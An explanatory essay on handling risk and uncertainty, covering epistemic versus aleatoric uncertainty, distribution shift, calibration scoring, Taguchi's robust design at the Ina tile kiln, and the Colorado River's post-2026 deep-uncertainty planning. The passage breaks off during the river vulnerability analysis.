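# Managing risk and uncertainty so that systems behave acceptably when conditions change

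## Risk, uncertainty and robustness

Managing risk and uncertainty means acting sensibly when the result depends on things nobody fully knows. An engineer sets the height of a dam before the flood comes. A bank sets money aside for future losses, and a hospital that installs a machine-learning model has to decide how far to trust it with patients unlike those in its training data. All of them need to state what they do not know, limit the harm a mistake can do, and keep behaviour acceptable when conditions differ from those they planned for. Most of the principles come from engineering, water planning and banking, and developers of AI systems have since borrowed many of them.

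Every method in the field depends on an assumption about conditions, for instance that next year's weather will resemble that of the last thirty years. A method can work well for a long time and then fail because its assumption has stopped being true without anyone noticing. Rain forecasts for a familiar town and then an unfamiliar one illustrate the field's terms.

### Measurable and unmeasurable chances

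A forecaster has worked in one town for thirty years. Her records show rain on half of the days when the wind blows from the sea, so on those days she forecasts a 50% chance of rain. She then moves to a valley town she has never visited, where she has no records and no colleague to ask. When the wind blows from the sea there, she forecasts 50% again because she has no better estimate.

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) gives the classic account of how risk differs from uncertainty. Under risk, probabilities can be calculated, like the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die, or estimated by counting past cases, as when an insurer tabulates fires among similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works faces uncertainty, because his situation is so nearly unique that he can neither calculate the probabilities nor find similar cases to count. He forms an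 estimate, and usually a second estimate of how far to trust the first.

Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. The difference mattered to him because a business can pool many measurable hazards and treat the losses as a fixed cost, like rent, while unmeasurable ones leave room for profit and loss. The forecaster's first 50% is a risk in this sense. Her second is close to an uncertainty, but she has seen other valleys and so has something to compare with. Knight himself drew the distinction less sharply than the two-way split that bears his name. He held that counted frequencies shade into estimates by degrees, since no two buildings are quite alike and almost every judgment has some basis of comparison.

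Now suppose the valley town asks her to help plan a storm drain that must last until 2090. Planners call this a problem of deep uncertainty. According to *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a short guide from the US policy research organisation RAND, deep uncertainty arises when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities, or the value of the possible outcomes. Climate modellers may disagree about whether the valley will grow wetter. Nobody may be able to defend a single probability distribution for a cloudburst in 2080. Householders by the river and taxpayers on the hill will value a dry cellar differently, and more rainfall data will not resolve their disagreement.

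RAND recommends looking for a plan that does tolerably well across many plausible futures and that people can adjust as they learn, rather than the plan that is best for one forecast. Decision theorists have several rules for finding such a plan. One, maximin, ranks options by their worst outcome. Others use regret, the difference between what a choice yielded and what the best choice for that future would have yielded.

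### Chance and ignorance behind one number

Machine-learning researchers instead distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the thing predicted, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more or better data can reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of a weather forecaster, who can be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or quite unsure of a 20% estimate based on little data.

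Some invented numbers show how the two kinds combine. Say that valleys come in two sorts. In an open valley a sea wind brings rain nine days in ten; in a sheltered one, hills block the clouds and it brings rain one day in ten. The forecaster thinks the two sorts equally likely, so her probability is half of 0.9 plus half of 0.1, which is 0.5. Write $Y$ for whether it rains and $J$ for the sort of valley. The standard decomposition is

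$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid J) + I(J;Y).$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the total uncertainty, which is one bit for a fair coin toss. The aleatoric part, $H(Y \mid J)$, is the uncertainty that would remain if she knew the valley. The epistemic part is the mutual information $I(J;Y)$, the uncertainty that this knowledge would remove. In the valley, the one bit splits into 0.47 aleatoric and 0.53 epistemic, while in her home town the whole bit is aleatoric.

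The public hears "50%" both times. If people must decide immediately whether to take an umbrella, the difference may not matter, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesian statisticians often argue this way. The difference matters when someone can wait, collect observations or decline to answer.

More training data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, though many researchers define it as the part that more training data removes. Her home records don't show which sort of valley she has moved to, and another thousand years of them wouldn't either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026), a single-author preprint, proves this for a construction with the same structure. The usual measure counts the 0.53 bits as epistemic, yet data from the training location never reduce them. Observations from the valley reduce them very fast. If $\varepsilon$ is the chance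 of an exceptional day, here 0.1, then $k$ observations push the epistemic part below $(2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)})^k$ in natural-log units, so ten windy days in the valley leave less than 0.01 bits.

Data helps little when only a small fraction of it is relevant. Even if one home record in a thousand came from the valley, Young's bound implies that 780 records would still leave at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty. Young therefore distinguishes ignorance that more of the same data can remove from ignorance that requires data from elsewhere. The proof shows that the second kind exists, but it doesn't establish how often that kind dominates in practice, which is an empirical question.

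The border between chance and ignorance also depends on the model. If the forecaster gets a barometer, her 50% days may divide into days near 90% and days near 10%, which would show that what looked like pure chance was partly a lack of information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that an extra input lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because the model has more to learn and so needs more data. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise treats noise as irreducible only within a chosen modelling framework. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that two terms cannot cover all the distinct quantities researchers want to discuss. The terms remain useful if whoever uses them also specifies the model and the data that someone could realistically collect.

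### Three ways for the data to change

The move from one town to another is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it meets in use. Let $x$ stand for the inputs (wind, pressure) and $y$ for the answer (rain or no rain). In the notation of Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, a survey revised in 2026, a shift between a source environment $e_s$ and a target environment $e_t$ means

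$$P(x,y \mid e_s) \neq P(x,y \mid e_t).$$

A joint probability factors as either $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$ or $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, and researchers name each kind of distribution shift after the factor that changes.

In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Suppose a driver who has learned her car's braking distance on town streets joins a motorway. She now drives at unfamiliar speeds, though the physics of braking hasn't changed. Her estimates can still be badly wrong, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A linear rule that fits well between 30 and 50 km/h may greatly underestimate the distance at 120 km/h.

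In label shift, $P(y)$ changes while $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems* (Balditsyn, Lalanda and colleagues, 2025) also uses this definition. Winter flu is an example. Suppose that all year, 80% of people with flu have both a cough and a fever, as do 10% of everybody else. In summer, when 2% of a doctor's patients have flu, a patient with both symptoms has about a 14% chance of having it. In winter, when 20% have flu, the chance is 67%.

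Concept shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the relation between input and answer. For example, a commuter who reaches the platform at 8:10 has always caught her train. After a new timetable moves the departure to 8:05, she arrives at the same time and misses it.

Label shift also changes $P(y \mid x)$, as the flu figures show, so the name of a shift is informative only together with what stays fixed. What stays fixed also determines how to correct for the shift. For covariate shift, Liu and colleagues describe importance reweighting, which multiplies each training example's contribution to the error by the ratio of its probability in the target environment to its probability in the source. This fails in the motorway case, because someone who has never driven at 120 km/h has no example to give extra weight. For label shift, the doctor needs only the new share of flu patients. Concept shift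 is harder because the commuter's arrival times look exactly as before, and only a missed train or someone who has read the timetable can reveal the change.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a sudden change of distribution undermines both the prediction and the assessment of its uncertainty. For example, one can put a sound interval around the bias of a coin after a long run of tosses, but the interval is useless if somebody may swap the coin.

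### Checking a stated probability

A forecast of 80% is hard to fault on any single day. Over many days one can check its calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency: of all the days with an 80% forecast, about 80% should be wet. Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into a number. Sort the $N$ forecasts into bins, take the gap in each bin between the average forecast $\bar f_m$ and the observed frequency $\bar o_m$, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the forecasts:

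$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\bar o_m - \bar f_m\right|.$$

For an image classifier the same formula compares the model's confidence with its share of correct answers.

Calibration alone is a weak demand. Somebody who knows that it rains on 60% of days, and who says "60%" every morning, has perfect calibration and tells people nothing about tomorrow in particular. Forecasters therefore also use proper scoring rules, penalties that are smallest on average when a person reports exactly what she believes. The best known is the score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, the mean squared difference between the forecast $f$ and the outcome $o$, with $o = 1$ for rain and $o = 0$ for none:

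$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2.$$

The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast $f$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect score is zero. If the true chance of rain is $p$, the expected penalty is $p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2$, which rearranges to $(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The second term comes from randomness in the weather, which no forecast can remove. The first term is zero only when $f = p$, so overstating or understating the chance of rain raises the expected penalty. The absolute difference, $|f-o|$, lacks this property, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 60% would minimize the expected penalty by announcing 100%.

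Ann and Ben each forecast the same five days. Ann says 60% every time.

| Day | Weather | Ann | Ann's penalty | Ben | Ben's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 2 | dry | 60% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.04 |
| 3 | rain | 60% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 4 | dry | 60% | 0.36 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 5 | rain | 60% | 0.16 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Mean | | | 0.240 | | 0.108 |

Ben's score is less than half of Ann's, even though his forecast for day 4 leaned the wrong way and accounts for two thirds of his total penalty. Ann is better calibrated, however. Her average forecast of 60% matches the three rainy days out of five, and her ECE is zero. Ben's ECE depends on the bins. With a separate bin for each figure he stated, it is 0.28. With one bin below 50% and one above, it drops to 0.04, because his four higher forecasts average 75% and it rained on three of those four days. Five days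 are far too few to judge calibration, and even with large samples an ECE means little unless the bins are reported with it.

Both measures depend on the place as well as the forecaster. If Ann moves to a town where it rains on 20% of days and keeps forecasting a 60% chance of rain, her expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.32. The weather there is easier to predict than at home, so the unavoidable part of her score falls from 0.24 to 0.16, but her own error now adds another 0.16.

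### A complete claim of robustness

Robustness is the degree to which performance stays acceptable across a stated range of conditions. The valley town plans an outdoor concert and a supplier offers a "robust" tent. The word means nothing until the organisers know which behaviour the supplier has in mind (the tent stays up, or the audience stays dry), under which conditions (for example, rain up to 40 mm an hour with gusts up to 60 km/h), and how bad a result is still acceptable (for example, wet shoes in the outer rows but no water on the stage). A decision $d$ is robust over a set of conditions $S$ at tolerance $\tau$ if its loss satisfies $L(d,s) \le \tau$ for every $s$ in $S$. Some users require this only for a stated share of $S$, and banks limit the average loss within the worst few per cent of outcomes, which they call expected shortfall.

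Nobody can refute the supplier's claim unless it states the range of conditions, the tolerance and the behaviour. If the range is missing, the supplier can say after any collapse that the tent was not meant for that weather. If the tolerance is missing, the supplier can call any result close enough, and if the behaviour is missing, the supplier can point to poles that held even though the audience got wet. The phrase "robust to distribution shift" is incomplete in the same way until somebody names the shifts. Widening the range usually has drawbacks in ordinary weather too, because a stronger tent is heavier and more expensive. How far to widen it is a judgment about what might happen, so the choice of $S$ is still uncertain, but the assumption is now in writing, where others can dispute it.

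### Measuring uncertainty or measuring what a decision can withstand

A weather forecaster can estimate how uncertain she is, or she can ask how wrong her picture of the weather would have to be before her forecast changed from "rain" to "dry". Detavernier and De Bock (2026) compare these two approaches for classifiers, programs that assign each case to a class, in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*.

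The simplest measure of a model's uncertainty is one minus the probability of the predicted class. Other methods train an ensemble, a group of models on resampled versions of the data, and treat disagreement among the members as the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Quantifying uncertainty becomes very hard under distribution shift, because nobody can tell how far the new conditions are from the old without labelled data from the new ones. Young proves that, under some training regimes, disagreement among independently trained networks shrinks to zero while epistemic uncertainty stays the same, so an ensemble can understate it.

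Robustness quantification measures how much a model's learned probability distribution can change before the predicted class does, instead of measuring how much uncertainty there is. The robustness of a prediction is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which replacing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the distribution with some other distribution changes the predicted class. In a simple version, it can be calculated from $\Delta$, the joint probability of the observed inputs with the predicted class minus their joint probability with the runner-up class. The most damaging replacement puts all its weight on the runner-up with those inputs, so the prediction flips when $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta = \varepsilon$, which gives $\varepsilon = \Delta/(1+\Delta)$.

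Two rain forecasts show how robustness differs from ordinary confidence. A sea wind with falling pressure occurs on 10% of days and brings rain on 90% of them, which gives $\Delta = 0.09 - 0.01 = 0.08$ and a robustness of about 0.074. A sea wind with summer fog occurs on only 0.1% of days and also brings rain on 90% of them. Here $\Delta$ is 0.0008, and the robustness is about the same. The model is 90% confident in both forecasts, but an error in less than 0.1% of its probability distribution could overturn the second.

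Detavernier and De Bock tested eight measures on 14 small public data sets of at most 3,000 cases each, with two types of classifier. They scored each measure by discarding the least reliable predictions first and averaging the accuracy of the rest over all discard rates. In the ordinary setting, the simple global measure above did not come first on any data set. A local variant, which perturbs the model's separate parameters and keeps its structure, came first on 6 data sets with the first classifier and 7 with the second. They then cut the training set to 50 cases and corrupted a fifth of its feature values to imitate a shift. They tabulate the results of this harder setting across all the data sets only for the first classifier, with which the local variant came first on 9.

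That gives the idea only limited support. Some of the wins are by less than 0.01, the shift was artificial, and the tests included no neural networks or images. The researchers also merged the two rankings and report that the combination does best in most cases. With the local measure, many of those successes are ties in which the procedure had given all the weight to one ranking. The merged ranking strictly beat both originals on 4 of the 14 data sets with one classifier and on 2 with the other. Merging with the weaker global measure worked better for the first classifier, beating both on 8 of 14.

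A robustness figure measures how far conditions could move before the prediction changes, but not how far they have moved. Anyone who has to act on the prediction therefore still needs a rough idea of how large a change is plausible. A prediction can also be very robust but wrong from the start, if the model learned the wrong thing thoroughly.

### The subject in AI safety research

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, lists robustness to distributional change among five practical research problems in AI safety. Its example is a cleaning robot whose habits, learned in an office, might be dangerous on a factory floor. The researchers wanted such a robot to recognise unfamiliar surroundings and behave safely in them. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, treats these two goals separately. It places withstanding unusual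 events and attacks under robustness, and detecting anomalies and stating confidence honestly under monitoring.

Liu and colleagues have since tried to replace loose analogies between distribution shift and safety with formal ones. They match particular causes of shift with particular safety issues and identify where a method for one also works for the other, or where each problem can be reduced to the other. They use a broad notion of safety that includes fairness and wide access to AI research. For example, they pair covariate shift with data pruning, which selects a small training set that poorer laboratories can afford to use.

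## A tile factory that made its process tolerate an uneven kiln

In the 1950s the Ina Tile Company in Japan bought a tunnel kiln from West Germany for $2 million. The kiln heated unevenly, so the tiles came out in different sizes. Tiles near the outside of the stack had a different average size from those inside, and their sizes varied more. About 30% of the output was defective, according to *Recent Developments in Quality Control* (Mullins, 1991), the text of a public lecture by a Dublin statistician.

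The obvious remedy, evening out the heat, would have cost an estimated $500,000. Genichi Taguchi, an engineer then applying statistical experiments to industrial problems, suggested leaving the kiln alone and changing the clay mixture so that tile size would depend less on temperature. The company's engineers and chemists listed seven things they could vary, including the lime content and the amount of agalmatolite, a soft stone that was the most expensive ingredient. They then tried eight combinations at production scale. Lime mattered most, and defects fell from about 30% to about 1% when the company raised it from 1% to 5% of the mixture. Lime was also the cheapest ingredient, and the experiment showed that the company could save on agalmatolite without producing more defects.

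The experiment itself seems well attested. Tatebayashi and Nagata (2021), in *Consideration of Taguchi Method for Kototsukuri-Shihou*, date it to 1953 and add that Taguchi compared the size, warping and gloss of tiles from seven positions in the kiln. The figures have weaker support, since Mullins took the case from works that Taguchi and other advocates of his method published in 1985 and 1986, some thirty years later. Neither account gives the number of tiles or the results of the eight runs, so a reader cannot recompute the drop in defects. Accounts also differ about the kiln. *What is a Taguchi design (also called an orthogonal array)?*, a help page from the software company Minitab, says that a new kiln would have cost too much, whereas in Mullins's version the kiln was already new and the expensive option was to correct it. The fall from 30% to 1% is plausible, but the evidence for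 it comes from people who promoted the method.

### Taguchi's parameter design

Tatebayashi and Nagata describe three ways a manufacturer can deal with unwanted variation: find and remove the source, correct the output afterwards, or weaken the source's effect on the product. Taguchi turned the third into a procedure he named parameter design, which Western engineers usually call robust design.

The engineers first decide what to measure and what value to aim for. They then sort the factors that affect the result into control factors and noise factors. The designer can set control factors, such as the lime content. Noise factors, such as the temperature at a tile's place in the kiln, are those the designer cannot control, or chooses not to control, in use. During the experiment, however, the engineers set the noise factors on purpose.

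Next the engineers draw up two tables: an inner array of combinations of control settings and an outer array of combinations of noise conditions. They test every combination in the inner array under every condition in the outer one, which shows how much the result varies across the noise conditions for each combination of control settings. They choose the settings that keep this variation small, and bring the average back to the target by adjusting another factor that moves the average without affecting the variation. A last set of trials checks the chosen settings.

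Mullins borrows an illustration from the statistician George Box and his colleagues. A company wants to sell a cake mix of flour, sugar and egg, and a tasting panel scores the cakes out of ten. When baked as the packet instructs, the current mix scores 6.7, and only one of eight alternatives does better, with 6.9. But customers' ovens run hot or cold, and customers forget the time, so the company bakes all nine mixes again under four combinations of wrong temperature and wrong time. The current mix drops as low as 3.4, while the mix that scored 6.9, which has more flour and egg and less sugar, never falls below 5.0.

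Taguchi limited the number of trials by using orthogonal arrays. These tables contain only some of the possible combinations, balanced so that experimenters can separate the average effect of one factor from those of the others. Seven ingredients at two levels each allow 128 combinations, of which Ina tried eight. Using so few trials requires assuming that the ingredients mostly act independently of one another.

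### The cost of missing a target

Under a pass-or-fail rule, a tile just inside the size limit costs nothing and a tile just outside it is a reject. Taguchi thought that loss grows gradually, because customers differ in how large a deviation they can tolerate, and he approximated it with a quadratic function:

$$L = k(y-T)^2.$$

Here $y$ is the measured value and $T$ the target. If a deviation of $\Delta$ costs $A$, then $k = A/\Delta^2$. Mullins gives Taguchi's example of a television circuit that should deliver 115 volts. If the output is 25 volts too high or too low, the set becomes unusable, and repair or replacement costs 30,000 yen on average, so $k$ is 48 yen per squared volt. A set that leaves the factory at 112 volts costs its buyer an expected 432 yen, though the factory could correct it for 100 yen. By this reasoning, the factory should correct any set more than about 1.4 volts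 off target. This tight limit depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, and Mullins concedes that estimating the loss function seems "fraught with difficulties".

The formula is useful for comparing designs because its average splits into two parts. Let $\mu$ be the mean of $y$ and $\sigma^2$ its variance across the conditions of use. Writing $y - T$ as $(y-\mu) + (\mu - T)$ and squaring gives

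$$E[L] = k\,E\big[(y-\mu)^2\big] + 2k(\mu - T)\,E[y-\mu] + k(\mu-T)^2.$$

The middle term vanishes because deviations from the mean average out to zero, which leaves

$$E[L] = k\big[(\mu-T)^2 + \sigma^2\big].$$

A process can therefore lose money by being off target on average or by varying around its average.

In an invented example, the target size for a tile is 100 mm and a deviation of 2 mm costs 40 yen, so $k$ is 10 yen per squared millimetre. The kiln has a cool, a middle and a hot zone, each holding a third of the tiles.

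| Recipe | Cool | Middle | Hot | Mean | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old clay | 102 mm | 100 mm | 98 mm | 100 mm | 2.67 | 26.7 yen |
| New clay | 101.5 mm | 101 mm | 100.5 mm | 101 mm | 0.17 | 11.7 yen |
| New clay, mould 1% smaller | 100.5 mm | 100 mm | 99.5 mm | 100 mm | 0.16 | 1.6 yen |

The new clay's error is nearly the same throughout the kiln, so a slightly smaller mould removes most of it. Changing the mould can't do that for the old clay, because its tiles are too large in one zone and too small in another. An inspector who accepts everything within 2 mm of the target would miss this difference, because every tile in the table would pass. Judged by its average alone, the new clay would look worse than the old one.

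### Why the recipe can cancel the heat

The new clay works because it changes the effect of temperature on size. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Asilahijani, Steiner and MacKay (2009), in *Reducing Variation in an Existing Process with Robust Parameter Design*, write the simplest case as

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Z + \beta_2 x + \beta_3 xZ + R,$$

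where $Z$ is the noise factor, $x$ the control factor and $R$ the variation from everything else. Collecting the terms in $Z$ shows that the output responds to noise with a slope of $\beta_1 + \beta_3 x$. The designer looks for a value of $x$ that brings this slope close to zero.

In the table above, let $Z$ be −1, 0 and 1 for the three zones, and let $x$ be 0 for the old clay and 1 for the new. With the original mould, the sizes follow $Y = 100 - 2Z + x + 1.5xZ$. The slope in $Z$ is −2 for the old clay and −0.5 for the new. Without the interaction term, the new clay would make every tile 1 mm larger and leave the variance at 2.67. If no control factor interacts with the noise, changing the control factors can't reduce the variation the kiln causes, and the experimenter has to fix the kiln.

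When a response is curved, variation can also be reduced by operating where the curve is flatter. In the television circuit, the output voltage depends on the gain of a transistor, and the gain of cheap parts drifts by up to 30%. At a gain of 20, the circuit delivers the desired 115 volts, but the drift spreads the output over 23 volts. At a gain of 40, where the curve is flatter, the same drift spreads it over only 5 volts. The average is then off target, but a resistor can bring it back to 115 volts without affecting the spread.

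Flattening the response to a noise factor reduces variation more when that factor causes more of it. Asilahijani and colleagues calculate that if one noise factor contributes as much to the standard deviation as all the other causes together, removing its effect reduces the total standard deviation by only about 30%. If it contributes half as much as the others, the reduction is about 10%. They therefore advise manufacturers to find the dominant cause first.

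### The quarrel over signal-to-noise ratios

In the 1970s Taguchi introduced a single score for each row of the inner array, so that engineers could find good settings without a complicated analysis. For a product with a target value, the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\eta = 10\log_{10}\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The old clay scores 35.7 and the new clay 47.9, where higher is better. Changing the mould scales the mean and the standard deviation by the same proportion, so the score stays at 47.9. This is why Taguchi could tell engineers to maximise the score first and correct the average afterwards.

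That advice is sound when variation grows in proportion to the average. *Taguchi Analysis*, a Purdue University text, shows that the two steps then also minimise the expected squared loss. Otherwise, the ratio can mislead. If one setting gives a mean of 100 and another a mean of 110, both with a standard deviation of 1, the second scores higher although it is no steadier. Mullins reports that Box could connect the ratio with the loss function only by making assumptions about the distribution of the data. *Performance-Measures Independent of Adjustment*, a published comment on an attempt to generalise Taguchi's ratios, also states that the ratios minimise expected loss only under certain assumptions about the loss and the process.

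Two other common ratios, for results that should be as small or as large as possible, drew harsher criticism. The first uses the average of $y^2$, which equals $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$. A process that always gives 5 therefore gets the same score as one that averages 3 with a standard deviation of 4. Their quadratic losses are equal, but an engineer can't tell from the score which factors reduce variation. *Chapter 12 Supplemental Text Material*, a supplement to a statistics textbook, strongly advises against using either ratio. It recommends separate models for the mean and for the logarithm of the variance.

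The supplement's main example is an experiment on a connector for car engines, which had to grip a nylon tube as firmly as possible. The experimenters tested nine combinations of four control factors under each of eight combinations of storage time, temperature and humidity. They ran 72 tests but could not estimate any interactions among the control factors. The supplement describes a 32-test design that would have provided cleaner information. It also criticizes choosing the best level of each factor from its average, and gives a small table of results in which this method leads to a combination that yields 13 when another yields 14.

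The experimenters checked their final choice with five more tests and reported good results. But all five used the shorter storage time, the lower temperature and the drier air, so they could not show whether the grip would stay strong in heat and damp.

In 1992 the journal *Technometrics* published a 35-page panel discussion of the dispute, *Taguchi's parameter design* (Nair, Abraham and colleagues, 1992). The participants included Box and Raghu Kacker, one of the statisticians who had tried to generalise the ratios. Few of the critics rejected Taguchi's aim, and Mullins found that most of the disagreement was about his methods. Box himself had argued in *The Scientific Context of Quality Improvement* that companies must experiment while they are still designing a product, because later refinement only partly makes up for flaws in the design.

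### Replies, and a shorter experiment

Taguchi's supporters often defended his methods by saying that they work. The textbook supplement replies that guesswork sometimes works too, as does changing one factor at a time. It says most of the successes came at companies that had never used well-designed experiments, so even an inefficient one was an improvement. That explanation is reasonable, but only a direct comparison would show how much those companies would have gained from better designs. The supplement allows that 72 tests may be no great burden for a factory that makes cheap parts in large numbers, but they matter a great deal to a company that makes aircraft.

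A better defence of testing under deliberate noise is that it takes fewer samples than estimating variation from ordinary production, as Tatebayashi and Nagata note. They also report that Taguchi added the ratios for small and large results after American engineers, who mostly worked with defect counts and strength measurements, discussed their data with him in 1980. He argued against using such data, and Japanese engineers have hardly used these two ratios since the 1990s because they prefer experiments on how a product responds to its input.

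Statisticians meanwhile kept the noise factors and replaced the crossed arrays. In a combined array, control and noise factors share one table, and the experimenter chooses the rows so that the interactions of most interest can be estimated. The 32-test design for the connector is of this kind. The experimenter then fits a response surface, an equation that predicts the result from all the factors together. With the simple equation above, and with $Z$ and $R$ independent, the variance at any control setting $x$ follows directly:

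$$\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid x) = (\beta_1 + \beta_3 x)^2\,\sigma_Z^2 + \sigma_R^2.$$

A second equation gives the mean, so the designer can search for a setting that keeps the variance low and the mean on target. The equations also show which interaction produced the improvement, but a single score per recipe does not. The prediction is still reliable only if the equation has the right form and $\sigma_Z$ matches the variation the product will meet in use.

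### Noise factors nobody thought to include

Parameter design protects a product only against the noise factors the experiment included, and only over the range it covered. *Taguchi Analysis* warns that experimenters can easily leave out an important variable without knowing it. A recipe that tolerates uneven heat may still crack when the clay arrives wetter than usual. The same limit applies when developers vary the conditions in which they train an AI model or test an agent.

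Experienced people can also choose a factor that hardly matters. Asilahijani and colleagues re-examine an experiment on gears that warped during heat treatment. The production team brainstormed three noise factors: the furnace track, the initial size of the teeth and which way up each gear lay in its basket. Testing tooth size was expensive because the gears had to be measured and sorted beforehand. In the 128 published measurements, tooth size changes the average warping by less than 2 units, while turning the gear over, the dominant factor, changes it from about 7 units to about 21.

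When the causes of variation are unknown, engineers can measure output at different times or places to capture the variation that occurs on its own. Asilahijani and colleagues call this a robustness experiment. Comparing tiles from seven positions in the Ina kiln fits the description, because heat differed between positions without anyone having to set it. For existing processes, however, they find that experiments which control a known dominant cause perform better. Measuring over time also captures only the variation that occurs during the trial, so if output changes mainly from one shift to the next, an experiment that ends within a single shift will miss that change.

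Taguchi's followers in Japan now concentrate on how steadily a product's output follows its input, such as how a truck responds to its steering wheel. Tatebayashi and Nagata say this should prevent even quality problems nobody has foreseen, but they offer no test of this. In the standard layout they print, the engineer still has to choose two noise conditions for each level of the input.

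## Choosing rules for the Colorado River without a forecast

River managers can't create a drought to test their rules, so they have to simulate the conditions the rules might meet, and someone has to choose those conditions. The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven US states and north-western Mexico. Its two main reservoirs are Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, and Lake Mead, further downstream behind Hoover Dam. The current rules for sharing shortages and moving water between the two lakes date from 2007 and expire at the end of 2026.

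The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, began formal work on new rules in June 2023. It released a draft environmental impact statement in January 2026 and the final version on 31 July, according to its *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations* page.

The river's oldest rule, the 1922 division of its water among the states, rests on an estimate that proved far too high. The states relied on an average flow of about 18 million acre-feet (maf) a year, or about 22 cubic kilometres, according to the Department of the Interior's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* (2026). From 2020 to 2024, people and evaporation took 13.1 maf a year, more than the river has supplied on average since 2000.

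### Why the Bureau gave no probabilities

An ordinary risk analysis would feed a set of possible river flows into a computer model and calculate how often Lake Powell falls too low. The draft's appendix on decision making under deep uncertainty, the Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), explains why the planners did not rely on that figure. Researchers expect the river to become drier, but they don't know how much or how fast, and they have no agreed way to estimate how likely each future is.

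The percentage also depends heavily on which flows go into the model. Planners measure the river by its natural flow at Lees Ferry in Arizona, which is roughly what would pass there if nobody upstream stored or used any water. In the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), the average is 14.6 maf a year for 1906–2024, 13.0 for 1988–2024 and 12.4 for 2000–2024. The river will therefore look much safer to a planner who samples from the whole record than to one who samples only from this century. A planner may overlook a real danger if the sampled flows are too high, and farms and cities may give up water unnecessarily if they are too low.

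The Bureau therefore asked in what share of a wide range of futures each set of rules meets a stated goal, and what kind of river flow makes it fail.

### The alternatives and the levels to protect

The draft compared five alternatives. No Action, which the law requires as a baseline, roughly follows the practice from before 2007. Basic Coordination covers what the government could do without new agreements among water users. Enhanced Coordination draws on ideas from tribes and federal agencies, and Maximum Operational Flexibility is based on a proposal by conservation organisations. Supply Driven sets the yearly release from Lake Powell mainly at 65% of the river's three-year average natural flow. The final version added a sixth, the Preferred Alternative, under which the government writes detailed rules for two years at a time within a ten-year framework.

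Each alternative must balance water kept in the lakes against water delivered to users. The Bureau of Reclamation's main threshold at Lake Powell is an elevation of 3,500 feet above sea level. Ten feet lower, Glen Canyon Dam can no longer generate electricity, and releasing water may damage the dam's outlets, according to the Bureau's *Hydrologic Resources* (2026). The corresponding threshold at Lake Mead is 975 feet, which is 25 feet above the level where Hoover Dam stops generating electricity. At 895 feet, known as dead pool, no water can pass Hoover Dam.

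### From 400 river flows to a robustness score

For the draft, the planners assembled 400 traces, each a possible sequence of river flows up to 2060. They combined each trace with three starting reservoir levels to get 1,200 futures, then simulated every alternative month by month in all of them. The final version also used 400 traces per alternative, according to a conference abstract from RiverWare (2026), the modelling software used for the simulation. The abstract does not give the number of starting levels, so the final total may differ from 1,200.

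The planners then defined each goal by four things: a quantity, a threshold, a preferred direction and a frequency. One goal, for example, is that Lake Powell's monthly elevation stays above 3,500 feet in 100% of months. A computer marks every future as a success or a failure, and the robustness of an alternative $d$ is its share of successes among the $N$ futures:

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[d \text{ meets the goal in future } s].$$

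Each term in the sum is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An alternative that meets the goal in 720 of 1,200 futures scores 60%. The planners use these scores to rank the alternatives and do not treat a score of 60% as a 60% chance of success. They ran more than 100 such analyses for 17 kinds of resource, including fish, air quality and electricity.

The score does not measure how badly an alternative fails. The simulation runs for 34 years, or 408 months, and under the strict goal for Lake Powell, one month below 3,500 feet counts the same as ten years below it. If the goal only had to be met in, say, 90% of months, an alternative could fail briefly and still pass, so the choice of frequency can change the ranking.

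### Finding the flows that break a set of rules

The vulnerability analysis starts from the same successes and failures. For each future, the planners calculate 15 statistics of the river's flow, such as the flow in the driest single year and the average flow over the driest ten-year period and the wettest five-year period. They then use a version of the Patient Rule Induction Method to look for the statistic that best separates success from failure. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010), Bryant and Lempert had used this algorithm to search for troublesome scenarios.

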